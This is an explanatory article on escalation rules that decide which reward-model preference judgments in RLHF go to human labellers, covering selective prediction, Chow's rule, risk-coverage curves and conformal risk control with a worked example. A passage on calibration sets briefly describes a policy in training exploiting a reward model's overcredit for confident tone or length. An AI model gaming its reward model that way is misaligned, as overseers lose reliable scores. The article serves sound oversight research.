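# When should a reward model hand a judgment to people? Selective prediction, learning to defer and conformal guarantees

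## The escalation decision and what it should guarantee

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the outputs of an AI system in place of human judges. Developers train it on people's choices between pairs of answers, then use its scores to train the AI system. The scores cost much less than human judgments, but some are wrong. An escalation rule determines which judgments the reward model makes alone and which go to people.

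Three bodies of research supply such rules. In selective prediction, a model gives no answer when it is unsure. Learning to defer also takes into account the person who would take over, and hands them a case when they are more likely than the model to be right. Conformal methods set the threshold for handing over so that an error rate provably stays below a chosen level. Most of the guarantees in this research assume that future cases will resemble the cases people have already labelled. But an AI system in training changes its outputs in response to the reward model's scores, so later cases may not resemble the labelled ones.

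### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reward models are usually used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) divides the procedure into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimize the language model against the reward model's scores. RLHF is now one part of a longer process called post-training, which also includes reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

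*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern for much of this work with InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. The researchers hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers for GPT-3 to imitate. The contractors then ranked four to nine model answers to each prompt, which gave six to 36 pairwise comparisons per ranking.

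The reward model takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, *r*. Its training ties these numbers to the human choices through the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. The training loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the answer people chose. The loss is 0.13 if the chosen answer is two points ahead and 2.13 if it is two points behind. Training penalizes a large mistake much more than a narrow one.

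Only the difference between the scores of two answers to a prompt determines which one the reward model predicts people will prefer. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* that adding the same amount to every answer's score leaves these predictions unchanged, so a score of 3 has no meaning by itself. A pair of answers is a natural unit for escalation because the model gives a probability that one is preferred to the other.

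In the last step the language model becomes the *policy*: the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. The policy generates an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Ouyang and colleagues also subtracted a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. In the basic version of their method, training maximizes the average of

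r(x, y) − β log(π_new(y | x) / π_old(y | x))

where *x* is the prompt, *y* is the answer, π is the probability of the answer under each policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that has become ten times as probable as it was at the start loses 2.3β points. The reward model used human rankings on about 33,000 prompts. The reinforcement learning step used 31,000 prompts with no human labels at all, so every judgment in that step came from the reward model.

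### Where a judgment can go back to people

People can re-enter this loop at several points, the earliest being when preferences are collected. Developers now get many preference labels by prompting language models to compare two answers, a practice known as AI feedback. According to Lambert, recent work finds that the best balance is to send a set of challenging cases to people and most of the rest to AI feedback.

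People can also label new pairs between rounds of training. Ouyang and colleagues describe a cycle in which labellers compare outputs of the current best policy, and those comparisons train a new reward model and then a new policy. In practice, most of their comparisons came from earlier policies trained only on example answers. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the usual terms, offline RLHF for training on a fixed set of preferences and online RLHF for collecting more during training.

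Escalation during policy training is harder to arrange. Xu and colleagues built a system that comes close. When their reward model's uncertainty about a pair exceeds a threshold, the system sends the pair to a stronger language model, which returns a verdict while training continues. People can't easily replace that model. Lambert describes a typical contract for preference data as six weeks of weekly deliveries, so training would have to either pause until the labels arrived or continue without them.

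Developers face the same decision when they compare finished systems. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) starts from the problem of evaluating a million pairs of outputs, too many for people to label. Its judges are prompted language models, not reward models. Here, *judge* means any model that gives a verdict on a pair of outputs, so it covers both.

### The parts of the rule

Jung and colleagues write the rule in a form that applies directly to reward models. For each pair, the judge produces a verdict, A or B, and a confidence score between 0 and 1. If the score reaches a threshold λ, the verdict stands. Otherwise the judge gives no verdict. For a reward model, the simplest confidence score is the Bradley–Terry probability of the answer it ranks first. With a threshold of 0.8, a one-point lead in reward (73%) falls short and a two-point lead (88%) passes. Selective prediction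 covers how to choose the threshold. Under the last part of the rule, people judge the pairs that score below it.

Three terms for what happens to those cases are easy to confuse. *Abstention* means that the judge gives no verdict. In the system of Jung and colleagues, an abstained pair goes to a stronger model, and if the strongest model also abstains, the pair gets no verdict. *Escalation*, from here on, means that the case goes to a person, whose verdict then counts. *Deferral* adds a comparison between the judge and the person. Suppose the judge has a 65% chance of being right about a pair on which people are right only half the time. A threshold rule that escalates whenever the judge's chance is below 80% sends the pair to a person, but a deferral rule keeps it because the person is less likely to be right. If the judge has a 90% chance of being right on a medical question and a specialist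 has a 99% chance, the threshold rule keeps the pair, but a deferral rule may hand it over, depending on what the specialist's time costs.

One example will illustrate all the methods. A developer has 500 human-labelled pairs, each from a different prompt and none used to train the reward model. The developer will tolerate errors in at most 10% of the verdicts that the judge gives alone. At one threshold, the judge decides 300 pairs alone and the other 200 go to people. Of the judge's 300 verdicts, 25 contradict the human label. The counts are invented, but their scale is realistic. In an experiment on text summaries, Jung and colleagues used 500 labelled pairs and a 90% agreement target, and their judges gave a verdict on 55.7% of the pairs.

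### Three quantities called "coverage"

The literatures on escalation use "coverage" for largely unrelated quantities. In selective prediction, it is the share of cases the model answers. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) defines it as the probability that the system does not reject an input, and cites El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) for weighing it against error. From here on, this quantity is called the *acceptance rate*, and it is 60% in the example.

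A conformal predictor returns a set of labels instead of a single label. For a pair of answers, the set can be {A}, {B} or {A, B}. The predictor's coverage, called *set coverage* from here on, is the probability that the set contains the true label. A predictor that always returned {A, B} would have a set coverage of 100% but would never choose between the answers. In the running example, we can treat each accepted verdict as a one-label set and each abstention as {A, B}. The set then contains the human label in 275 + 200 = 475 of 500 cases, so set coverage on this sample is 95%.

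Research on offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns from a fixed collection of old data, uses "coverage" for the degree to which those data include the kinds of output a new policy produces. *Overlap* is a clearer name. If six of the 500 pairs contain answers in long bulleted lists, and the next policy writes most of its answers that way, overlap is poor even if the judge still accepts 60% of the new pairs. Xu and colleagues attribute much of reward models' unreliability to such gaps, since limited preference data cannot include every possible response. They cite a leading reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, that scored 46.6%, below the 50% expected from random guessing, on the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models can detect subtle changes in content and resist differences in style.

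| Name from here on | Where it is "coverage" | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | Selective prediction | Share of cases on which the judge's own verdict stands | 60% |
| Set coverage | Conformal prediction | Probability that the prediction set contains the true label | 95%, counting an abstention as {A, B} |
| Overlap | Offline reinforcement learning | Degree to which old data include the new policy's kinds of output | Depends on the next policy |

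### Three error rates

"The error rate is below 10%" is just as ambiguous. The *accepted error rate*, called selective risk in the literature, is the share of wrong verdicts among those the judge gave alone, here 25 of 300, or 8.3%. Dividing the same 25 errors by all 500 cases gives 5%, which Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) call generalized risk in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*. Generalized risk equals the acceptance rate times the accepted error rate (0.6 × 8.3%). In this example, it also equals 100% minus the set coverage of 95%.

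The difference matters because a judge can keep its errors to 5% of all cases just by answering rarely. If it gave verdicts on only 50 pairs and got 25 of them wrong, the share over all cases would still be 5%, although half of its verdicts would be wrong. A guarantee of 95% set coverage would permit this. Traub and colleagues recommend the accepted error rate when a threshold is already in place and someone needs to know how far to trust an accepted answer. They prefer generalized risk for comparing whole methods across many thresholds. The developer's 10% target and the guarantee that Jung and colleagues offer both limit the accepted error rate.

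Neither figure includes mistakes by people. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, a framework for deciding whether an AI agent is fit for use in a business, measure the reliability of the machine and its reviewers together. Stated in terms of errors, their formula is:

combined error = acceptance rate × accepted error rate + escalated share × human error rate

In the example, the combined error rate is 5% plus 0.4 times the human error rate. If the reference answer is whatever the labeller chose, the second term is zero. Jung and colleagues use a stricter reference, the majority view of several annotators, so an individual can be wrong. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labellers agreed 72.6% of the time. If two labellers err independently and equally often on every pair, that level of agreement implies that each is wrong about 16% of the time. People would then make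 about 33 errors on the 200 escalated pairs, and the combined error rate would be 11.6%, even though the judge's own verdicts are within the target. To keep the combined rate to 10%, people could be wrong on at most 12.5% of the escalated pairs.

More labels can close the gap. On the same assumption, a majority vote of three people would be wrong about 7% of the time, which would bring the combined error rate to 7.9% but take 600 labels instead of 200. The assumption is probably too optimistic, because pairs that are difficult for a judge may also be difficult for people. Chatrath and colleagues warn that reviewers' accuracy on escalated cases may change with the threshold, because the rule does not pick those cases at random.

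The amount of human work also depends on how well the confidence score separates right verdicts from wrong ones. Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 AI agents on audits of patient records. Two had nearly the same accuracy when working alone, 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach a combined reliability of 76%, the first needed human review of 39.2% of its cases and the second 29.6%.

### The calibration set and exchangeability

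The 8.3% figure describes 300 pairs that already have human labels, but the developer needs to know about pairs that have none. The 500 labelled pairs form the *calibration set*, a set of human-labelled cases held out from training and used to set the threshold. They are held out because a reward model usually does better on pairs it was trained on, so its error rate on those would be misleadingly low.

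To carry a result from the calibration set to a new case, most methods assume *exchangeability*, which means that reordering the calibration cases and the new case does not change their joint probability. If a new pair is exchangeable with the 500 old ones, its confidence score is equally likely to take any rank among the 501, so a count on the old cases can support a claim about the new one. Chatrath and colleagues make the stronger assumption that their test cases are independent draws from one fixed distribution, which are always exchangeable.

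The assumption can fail even if the policy doesn't change. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that comparisons from a single ranking task are strongly correlated. Ranking nine answers to each of 14 prompts would produce 504 pairs, but we would learn much less from them about a new prompt than from 504 pairs that each had a different prompt. Each pair in the running example therefore comes from a different prompt.

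Optimization creates a more serious problem. The calibration pairs came from an earlier policy, and training then makes answers that the reward model scores highly more common, whether or not they deserve those scores. If the reward model gives too much credit to a confident tone, the new policy will produce more confident answers, and this weakness will affect more judgments than it did in the calibration set. People may label any given pair as they would have before, but the mix of pairs has shifted in a direction set by the reward model's scores, so old and new pairs are no longer interchangeable. The penalty in the RLHF objective limits how far the policy can move from its starting point, but the policy has to move some distance to improve.

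## Selective prediction: when a judge should abstain

As long as new pairs resemble the labelled ones, developers mainly have to decide how confident the judge must be before they accept its verdict. Engineers faced the same problem in the 1950s with machines that read printed characters, which could either guess at a smudged letter or reject it. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, assigned a loss to each outcome and looked for the rule with the lowest expected loss.

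### Chow's rule

Suppose that a wrong verdict costs 1, an abstention costs *d* and a correct verdict costs nothing. Let *p* be the probability that the judge's preferred verdict is right. If the verdict stands, the expected cost is 1 − *p*. If the judge abstains, the cost is *d*. Abstaining is cheaper when 1 − *p* is greater than *d*, which gives the rule:

abstain when p < 1 − d

To find *d*, the developer has to express both costs in the same unit. If a wrong verdict costs $10 and a human judgment costs $2, *d* is 0.2 and the threshold is 0.8. A one-point lead gives a confidence of 73%, so accepting the verdict has an expected cost of 0.27. Abstaining costs only 0.2, so the pair goes to a person. With a two-point lead, the expected cost of accepting falls to 0.12, so the verdict is accepted. The two costs are equal at a lead of ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39 points. If *d* were 0.5 or more,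 the judge would never abstain, because the likelier of two answers always has a probability of at least 50%.

This calculation assumes that the person is always right. If people also make mistakes, *d* has to include the expected loss from them. Learning to defer takes this loss into account.

In 1970 Chow showed that if we plot errors against abstentions, both as shares of all cases, the steepness of the curve at any point equals *d*. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) restates this result. In the running example, suppose the 300 pairs that the judge decides alone are those with a confidence of at least 0.8. The judge has about a 20% chance of being wrong on the least certain of them, so escalating five of these would remove one error on average. The five human judgments would cost $10, the same as one error.

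The developer in the example has an error target instead of a cost. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) separates these two problems. With a target, the best rule accepts as many cases as possible while keeping the error rate among accepted cases within the limit. A threshold of 0.9 is stricter than a 10% target requires. Every accepted pair would then have at most a 10% chance of error, so the average would be lower and people would label more pairs than necessary. At a threshold of 0.8, the accepted error rate in the example is 8.3%, because most accepted pairs are well above the threshold.

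### The risk–coverage curve

The developer can compare thresholds by sorting the 500 labelled pairs from the most to the least confident verdict and counting the errors among the verdicts each threshold would accept. The table shows the 25 errors in 300 verdicts alongside invented counts for other thresholds.

| Pairs accepted | Acceptance rate | Errors | Accepted error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 2 | 2.0% |
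| 200 | 40% | 10 | 5.0% |
| 300 | 60% | 25 | 8.3% |
| 400 | 80% | 52 | 13.0% |
| 500 | 100% | 95 | 19.0% |

Plotting the last column against the second gives the risk–coverage curve, a name from El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*. On these counts, the developer could accept somewhat more than 300 pairs before the error rate reached 10%. In *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026) use "coverage at risk" for the largest acceptance rate that keeps the observed error rate within a limit. Coverage at risk describes the labelled sample, so a guarantee for new pairs needs a further statistical step, which the next section covers.

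Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, which is the accepted error rate averaged over all acceptance rates. *Leveraging Data to Say No* (Sarkar, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this area to compare ways of scoring confidence, where a smaller area is better. The five rates in the table average 9.5%, which is a rough estimate of the area. If the confidence scores were random, the accepted error rate would be about 19% at every acceptance rate, so the area would also be about 19%. If all 95 errors had the lowest confidence scores, the five rates would average 3.8%.

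Two methods can have almost the same area under the curve but accept very different shares of answers at the error limit a developer needs. On mathematics questions, Rodriguez and Rohrbach compared their method with a separate classifier that predicts whether an answer is correct. The areas were almost equal, at 12.5% and 12.8%, but at an error limit of 1%, their method could accept 18.2% of the answers and the classifier only 5.9%.

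### Why the order matters more than the values

Suppose retraining the reward model doubles every lead. A confidence of 73% becomes 88%, and 88% becomes 98%. The model is now overconfident, but the pairs stay in the same order. If the developer keeps the threshold at 0.8, the judge accepts many pairs that it should have escalated. If the developer resets the threshold by counting errors on the labelled pairs, the threshold rises to about 0.94, and the judge accepts the same 300 pairs with the same 25 errors.

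Chow's rule needs accurate probabilities when someone sets the threshold from costs alone. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) reports that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. But the probabilities need to be accurate only near the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a rejection cost of 0.2, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96, since both are above the 0.8 threshold.

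A bad order is much harder to repair, because no threshold can separate right from wrong verdicts that have the same score. Rodriguez and Rohrbach examined language models that state a confidence with each answer. The usual training method rewards a confidence near 1 for a correct answer and near 0 for a wrong one, which tends to push the scores to the extremes. Their alternative sorts many answers by confidence, finds the thresholds for several error limits, and rewards the model for placing correct answers above those thresholds and wrong answers below them. Both models answered 73.1% of the mathematics questions correctly, but at an error limit of 5%, the acceptance rate was 0.8% with the usual training and 42.4% with the alternative.

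In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) found a similar benefit from learning a new score. They started with a language model's own estimate of whether its answer was correct and adjusted it to match observed accuracy. This adjustment changes the probabilities but adds no new information about the question. They then trained a second model to recognize correct answers. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, the second model raised the acceptance rate from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the error rate among accepted answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. Moving the threshold on the old score would normally improve one of these rates and worsen the other. The gain depended on the kind of question, though. On another set, NQ-Open, the new score did better than the old one but worse than a system that never answered.

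### Accepting only what cannot be wrong

El-Yaniv and Wiener asked whether a system could go further and accept a useful share of cases with no errors. They assumed that one rule in a known collection explains every label. Suppose people's preferences follow one of 1,000 candidate rules, and the 500 labelled pairs rule out all but three. The system accepts a verdict on a new pair only if all three rules give the same verdict, and otherwise abstains. Because the true rule is one of the three, an accepted verdict can't be wrong.

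El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that no other method with this zero-error guarantee can accept more cases. For a finite collection *F* of rules and *m* labelled cases, the acceptance rate is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no lower than

1 − O(|F| + ln(1/δ)) / m

where |F| is the number of rules and O(·) hides a constant factor. Doubling the number of labels therefore halves the bound on abstentions. With infinitely many rules the guarantee can disappear. Even for linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a straight boundary, some distributions of cases force any zero-error system to reject everything. El-Yaniv and Wiener could still guarantee useful acceptance rates for more favourable distributions, such as mixtures of bell-shaped clusters.

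This result assumes that some rule fits every label, but there may be no such rule for human preferences because labellers often disagree with each other. In *Agnostic Selective Classification*, Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011) extended the idea to such cases with a weaker guarantee. When the system does not abstain, it makes the same predictions as the best rule in the collection, including its errors. The exact method requires too much computation, so they approximated it.

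Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, took a more practical approach, which later work on judges follows. They left a trained network unchanged and set a threshold on its confidence. As a NIPS reviewer (2017) summarized the procedure, the user chooses a confidence score, an error limit and how certain the guarantee should be, then searches for a threshold that keeps errors within that limit with that certainty. Of the two scores they tried, the network's highest class probability worked better than one based on repeated runs with parts of the network switched off.

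Their best-known result, from 2017, was on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They counted a prediction as correct if the true label was among the network's top five guesses. They could guarantee, with probability 99.9%, an error rate of at most 2% on the images the network accepted, which were almost 60% of the test set. This showed that an ordinary neural network could have such a guarantee without any change to its training. The guarantee comes from bounding how far the error rate in a random sample is likely to fall below the true rate, so it covers new images only if they come from the same source as the labelled ones.

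### What to measure on a pair of answers

A single reward score has no clear meaning as a measure of confidence, unlike the probability an image classifier assigns to a label. Adding a constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt changes no predicted preference, and the constant can differ from one prompt to the next.

Xu and colleagues explain why a common measure of uncertainty is unreliable. Developers often train several reward models from different starting points and treat a large spread in their scores as a warning. Suppose one model scores A at 3 and B at 1, while another scores A at 8 and B at 6. A's scores differ by five points, but both models give A a two-point lead and an 88% chance of winning. A rule that escalated pairs because of this spread would send this pair to a person unnecessarily. Conversely, if both models score A at 3 but one scores B at 1 and the other scores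 B at 5, A's scores have no spread even though the models disagree about which answer is better.

The constant cancels when we subtract one score from the other, so the spread of the *lead* is meaningful. Xu and colleagues train a pairwise model, which reads the prompt and both answers and estimates the lead directly. They show the model each training pair in both orders so that it does not learn to favour the answer that comes first. Ratings of single answers on a fixed scale also reduce the problem because they fix the constant, but such data are scarcer than comparisons.

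### Disagreement and missing data

A judge may give answer A a 60% chance of being preferred for two reasons. If six out of ten people prefer A, even a perfect model would give it 60%. More labels would make that estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 100%, and whichever answer the judge picks, at least 40% of people will disagree. On another pair, nearly everyone might prefer A, but the model gives it 60% because its training data contain few similar answers, so more labels would help. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty *aleatoric* and the second *epistemic*.

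Xu and colleagues separate uncertainty about unfamiliar pairs from uncertainty due to human disagreement, using a last layer that also measures how far a pair lies from the training data. The layer produces a raw lead *g* and a number *u*, which is 1 for a pair that the training data fully cover and grows as the pair becomes less familiar. The final lead is *g*/*u*. A raw lead of two points gives a confidence of 88% when *u* is 1 but only 73% when *u* is 2. On two benchmarks, the model's accuracy fell as *u* rose. Xu and colleagues use *u* alone to decide which pairs go to a stronger language model, because a stronger model can't resolve a disagreement among people.

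Chow's rule doesn't distinguish between unfamiliar and contested pairs, because it penalizes every wrong verdict equally, whatever caused it. But a human label is more useful on an unfamiliar pair, where it is likely to correct the judge and developers can also use it for training. On a contested pair, a second person might well give the opposite label.

People often disagree about which of two answers is better. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, examined MultiPref, a dataset in which several people compared each pair of answers. In 45.6% of the pairs, at least two people preferred different answers overall. They disagreed much less about harm, with everyone agreeing in 87.1% of cases.

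### How much abstention helps a reward model

Wang and colleagues built a reward model that produces a range of possible scores for each answer. It refines random noise into a score step by step, using a language model's internal representation of the prompt and answer, and repeats this 32 times per answer. To compare A with B, they estimate the probability *p* that a score drawn for A exceeds one drawn for B, and define the uncertainty as 1 − |2*p* − 1|. The uncertainty is 0.2 when *p* is 0.9 and reaches its maximum of 1 when *p* is 0.5.

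Both versions of the model also deal with the arbitrary constant in the scores. One trains on ratings of single answers. The other trains on comparisons, but gives the chosen and rejected answers target scores symmetric around zero.

Wang and colleagues then dropped decisions, starting with the most uncertain, and measured accuracy on the rest. The table gives their results on two reward model benchmarks, RMB and PPE Correctness. In the "best of several" tasks, the model picked one answer from a group, and its uncertainty was the estimated probability that the runner-up was better than the one it picked.

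| Task | Accuracy at 100% acceptance | Accuracy at 70% acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| RMB helpfulness, pairs | 80.80% | 88.11% |
| RMB harmlessness, pairs | 73.97% | 78.52% |
| RMB helpfulness, best of several | 65.67% | 72.15% |
| RMB harmlessness, best of several | 61.24% | 68.23% |
| PPE mathematics (MATH) | 50.78% | 56.98% |
| PPE science questions (GPQA) | 44.73% | 48.32% |
| PPE general knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 60.94% | 62.85% |
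| PPE following instructions (IFEval) | 62.89% | 64.25% |
| PPE programming (MBPP+) | 69.43% | 70.42% |

When the model drops the 30% of helpfulness pairs it is least confident about, its error rate falls from 19.2% on all pairs to 11.9% on the rest, so a developer with a 10% target would have to escalate more than 30% of the pairs. These rates imply that the model was wrong on about 36% of the pairs it dropped. For every 100 pairs, having people judge those 30 would catch about 11 errors, compared with about six if they checked 30 pairs at random. On harmlessness pairs, 30 judgments chosen the same way would also catch about 11 errors, but random checks would catch about eight. The error rate on the remaining harmlessness pairs would still be 21.5%, because many of the model's mistakes about harm are among its more confident verdicts.

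The programming and general-knowledge results are weaker still. On MMLU-Pro, accuracy peaked at 63.66% when the model kept 80% of its decisions and fell when it kept only 70%. The decisions it dropped between those two levels must have been right about 69% of the time, more often than the ones it kept.

It is also unclear how much of the gain depends on having a whole range of scores, because neither set of selective-prediction results includes the simplest alternative, abstaining when the average scores of two answers are close. The uncertainty may also partly reflect disagreement among people. On answers that people rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4, the model's scores fell into separate clusters 37.6% of the time when the ratings were within a point of each other, and 55.5% when they were further apart. A rule based on this uncertainty would therefore send people many pairs that a single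 label can't settle.

Abstaining still helped more than choosing more cautiously. When Wang and colleagues required the model to decide every case and used the same scores to penalize answers with a wide spread, accuracy rose by less than 0.4 percentage points.

### When abstention makes some errors more common

A threshold that lowers the average error rate can raise the error rate for a particular kind of case. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues found this in classifiers that had learned misleading shortcuts (*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, 2020). In one of their five datasets, the task is to detect fluid around the lung from chest X-rays. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then fails on untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

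Jones and colleagues divided each dataset into groups according to the correct label and the shortcut, then raised the confidence threshold. Average accuracy improved on all five. The group with the lowest initial accuracy often did not benefit:

- On CelebA, where the task is to recognize hair colour and the shortcut is gender, accuracy in the worst group fell as the threshold rose. The more confident the model was about these photographs, the more likely it was to be wrong.
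- On the X-rays and two other datasets, accuracy in the worst group rose at some thresholds and fell at others.
- On MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy in the worst group rose from 65% to 75% when the model answered only half the cases. In the next-worst group it rose from 77% to 95%.

To explain the pattern, Jones and colleagues gave each prediction a margin, which is its confidence if it is correct and the negative of its confidence if it is wrong. A confidence threshold removes the predictions with margins near zero. In a group where most margins are positive, this usually removes a larger share of the errors than of the correct predictions. If a shortcut has pushed most of a group's margins below zero, the threshold can remove a larger share of the correct predictions than of the errors, leaving mainly confident mistakes.

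The same thing could happen when a reward model prefers long answers, although their experiments did not include reward models. Suppose people chose the shorter answer in 50 of the 500 pairs in the running example, and the reward model gets 25 of these wrong. It accepts 20 of the 50, including 12 that it gets wrong. Its error rate on the accepted pairs in this group is 60%, up from 50% without abstention. The error rate is 4.6% on the other 280 accepted pairs and still 8.3% on all 300.

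*Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (2021) reports the same effect for models that predict a number, such as a patient's medical costs, and traces it to the predictions, the uncertainty measure or both. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) and *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) raise a different concern, that models tend to be less certain about small or under-represented groups and so abstain on them more often. This puts those groups at a disadvantage if abstaining means that someone gets no answer. If the judge passes those cases to people instead, they get more human attention, and the greater danger is a group on which the judge is confidently wrong.

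Fairness can also be a reason to abstain. According to *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning*, Schreuder and Chzhen showed in 2021 that a classifier can't always satisfy certain fairness criteria if it has to decide every case, and Yin and colleagues designed methods in 2024 that balance abstentions across groups. Jones and colleagues tried to remove the gap before setting any threshold by training models to perform well on every group, and found that abstention then improved accuracy in all groups. This training requires someone to identify the groups in the data, and a developer who doesn't suspect a bias towards length would have no reason to label pairs by length. Checking each group separately also takes more labels. In the example, the 60% error rate is based on only 20 accepted pairs.

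## Guaranteeing the error rate among accepted judgments

The 8.3% error rate among accepted judgments in the running example comes from one set of 500 labelled pairs. Another set from the same source might have produced 20 or 35 errors instead of 25, so the rate on new pairs could still be above 10%. Conformal methods and exact statistical tests both account for this variation, but they guarantee different things, and the choice between them affects how many pairs people have to judge.

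### Split conformal prediction with two labels

Conformal prediction goes back to work by Vladimir Vovk and collaborators in the late 1990s. The split version sets its threshold on the calibration set. It first scores how badly a label fits a pair, and a simple score is one minus the judge's probability for that label. If the judge gives A a probability of 88%, A scores 0.12 and B scores 0.88.

For each of the 500 calibration pairs, the developer computes the score of the label that people chose, then sorts the 500 scores from lowest to highest. The highest scores belong to the judge's most confident mistakes. The cut-off *q* is the score in position

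⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ = ⌈501 × 0.9⌉ = 451

where *n* is the number of calibration pairs, α is the share of misses that the developer will tolerate, and the brackets mean rounding up. For a new pair, the prediction set contains every label with a score of at most *q*.

Suppose *q* is 0.7. If the judge gives A a probability of 88%, A's score of 0.12 is below the cut-off and B's score of 0.88 is above it, so the set is {A}. If the judge gives A only 65%, the scores are 0.35 and 0.65, both below the cut-off, so the set is {A, B}.

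If the pairs are exchangeable, the new pair's score for its true label is equally likely to have any of the 501 ranks. The set contains that label whenever the rank is 451 or lower, which happens with probability 451/501, or just over 90%. This holds regardless of how accurate the judge is.

The escalation rule is then to send a pair to a person unless its set contains exactly one label. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren et al., 2023) uses this rule for robots that plan with a language model, which ask a person when more than one action remains in the set. With two labels and a *q* of 0.7, the judge decides alone whenever its confidence is above 70%. So the rule is the familiar confidence threshold, and conformal prediction only supplies a new way to set it. If *q* is below 0.5, as it can be for a very accurate judge, the least certain pairs get an empty set, and the rule sends those to people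 too.

### What 90% set coverage leaves open

Suppose the predictor misses the human label on 100 of 1,000 new pairs, exactly the permitted 10%. It returns one label for 500 pairs and both labels for the rest. A set with both labels always includes the human label, so all 100 misses are among the 500 pairs the judge decides alone, and 20% of its accepted judgments are wrong. If a person decides the other 500 pairs without error, the judge and the person together are wrong on 100 of the 1,000, or 10%.

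Set coverage of 90% therefore limits the combined error rate of a judge and a faultless person to 10%. But the error rate among the judgments accepted from the judge can be as high as 10% divided by the acceptance rate.

In the running example, 49 of the 500 scores lie above the cut-off, and they belong to the judge's 49 most confident errors. The judge makes 25 errors in its 300 most confident verdicts and 52 in its 400 most confident. If the errors between those points are evenly spaced, the judge makes its 49th error at about 390 accepted pairs. The error rate among accepted pairs is then 12.6%, above the developer's 10% limit.

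The developer could ask for 95% set coverage instead. The cut-off would then allow 24 errors, and the judge would accept about 296 pairs, with an observed error rate of 8.1%. But 95% set coverage keeps the accepted error rate within 10% only if the judge accepts at least half of all new pairs, which the guarantee doesn't ensure. If the developer adjusts the level after looking at the calibration labels, the rank argument no longer applies.

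### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the method from misses to other kinds of loss. Each pair has a loss that depends on the threshold λ and is never more than some maximum *B*. A higher λ is stricter. The rule picks the lowest threshold at which

n/(n + 1) × empirical risk + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

where the empirical risk is the average loss on the *n* calibration pairs. The second term counts the new pair as if it had the worst possible loss.

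For example, let the loss be 1 if the judge accepts a pair and gets it wrong, and 0 otherwise. The average loss is then the generalized risk, or accepted errors as a share of all pairs. With *n* = 500, *B* = 1 and α = 0.1, the condition becomes (errors + 1)/501 ≤ 0.1, which allows up to 49 errors. This is the same limit as before, because split conformal prediction is a special case of conformal risk control. Conformal risk control also allows partial losses, so a developer could assign a loss of 1 to a verdict that favours a dangerous answer and 0.2 to a verdict on two nearly equal answers.

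The proof compares the chosen threshold with an ideal one. If we knew the new pair's loss, we could pick the lowest threshold at which the average loss over all 501 pairs is at most α. This ideal threshold doesn't depend on which of the 501 pairs is the new one, so by exchangeability the new pair's expected loss there is at most α. The actual rule assigns the new pair the largest possible loss, so its threshold is at least as strict as the ideal one. If a stricter threshold never increases a pair's loss, the expected loss at the actual threshold is also at most α.

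The last step requires a *monotone* loss, one that never rises as the threshold becomes stricter. Generalized risk is monotone because raising the threshold can only remove accepted errors. Angelopoulos and colleagues also show that, under mild further conditions, the expected loss is at least α − 2B/(n + 1), or 9.6% in the example, so it stays close to the allowed limit.

### Why the accepted error rate is not monotone

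The error rate among accepted verdicts can fall as the judge accepts more pairs. If the judge's most confident verdict is wrong and the next 19 are right, the error rate is 100% after one pair, 10% after ten and 5% after 20, so a stricter threshold would raise the error rate.

Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, writes the accepted error rate as an average over individual pairs. An escalated pair has a loss of α. An accepted pair has a loss of 0 if the verdict is right and 1 if it is wrong. The average loss is at most α exactly when the accepted error rate is at most α. The problem is that raising the threshold past a pair's confidence lowers the loss from 1 to α if the verdict is wrong, but raises it from 0 to α if the verdict is right.

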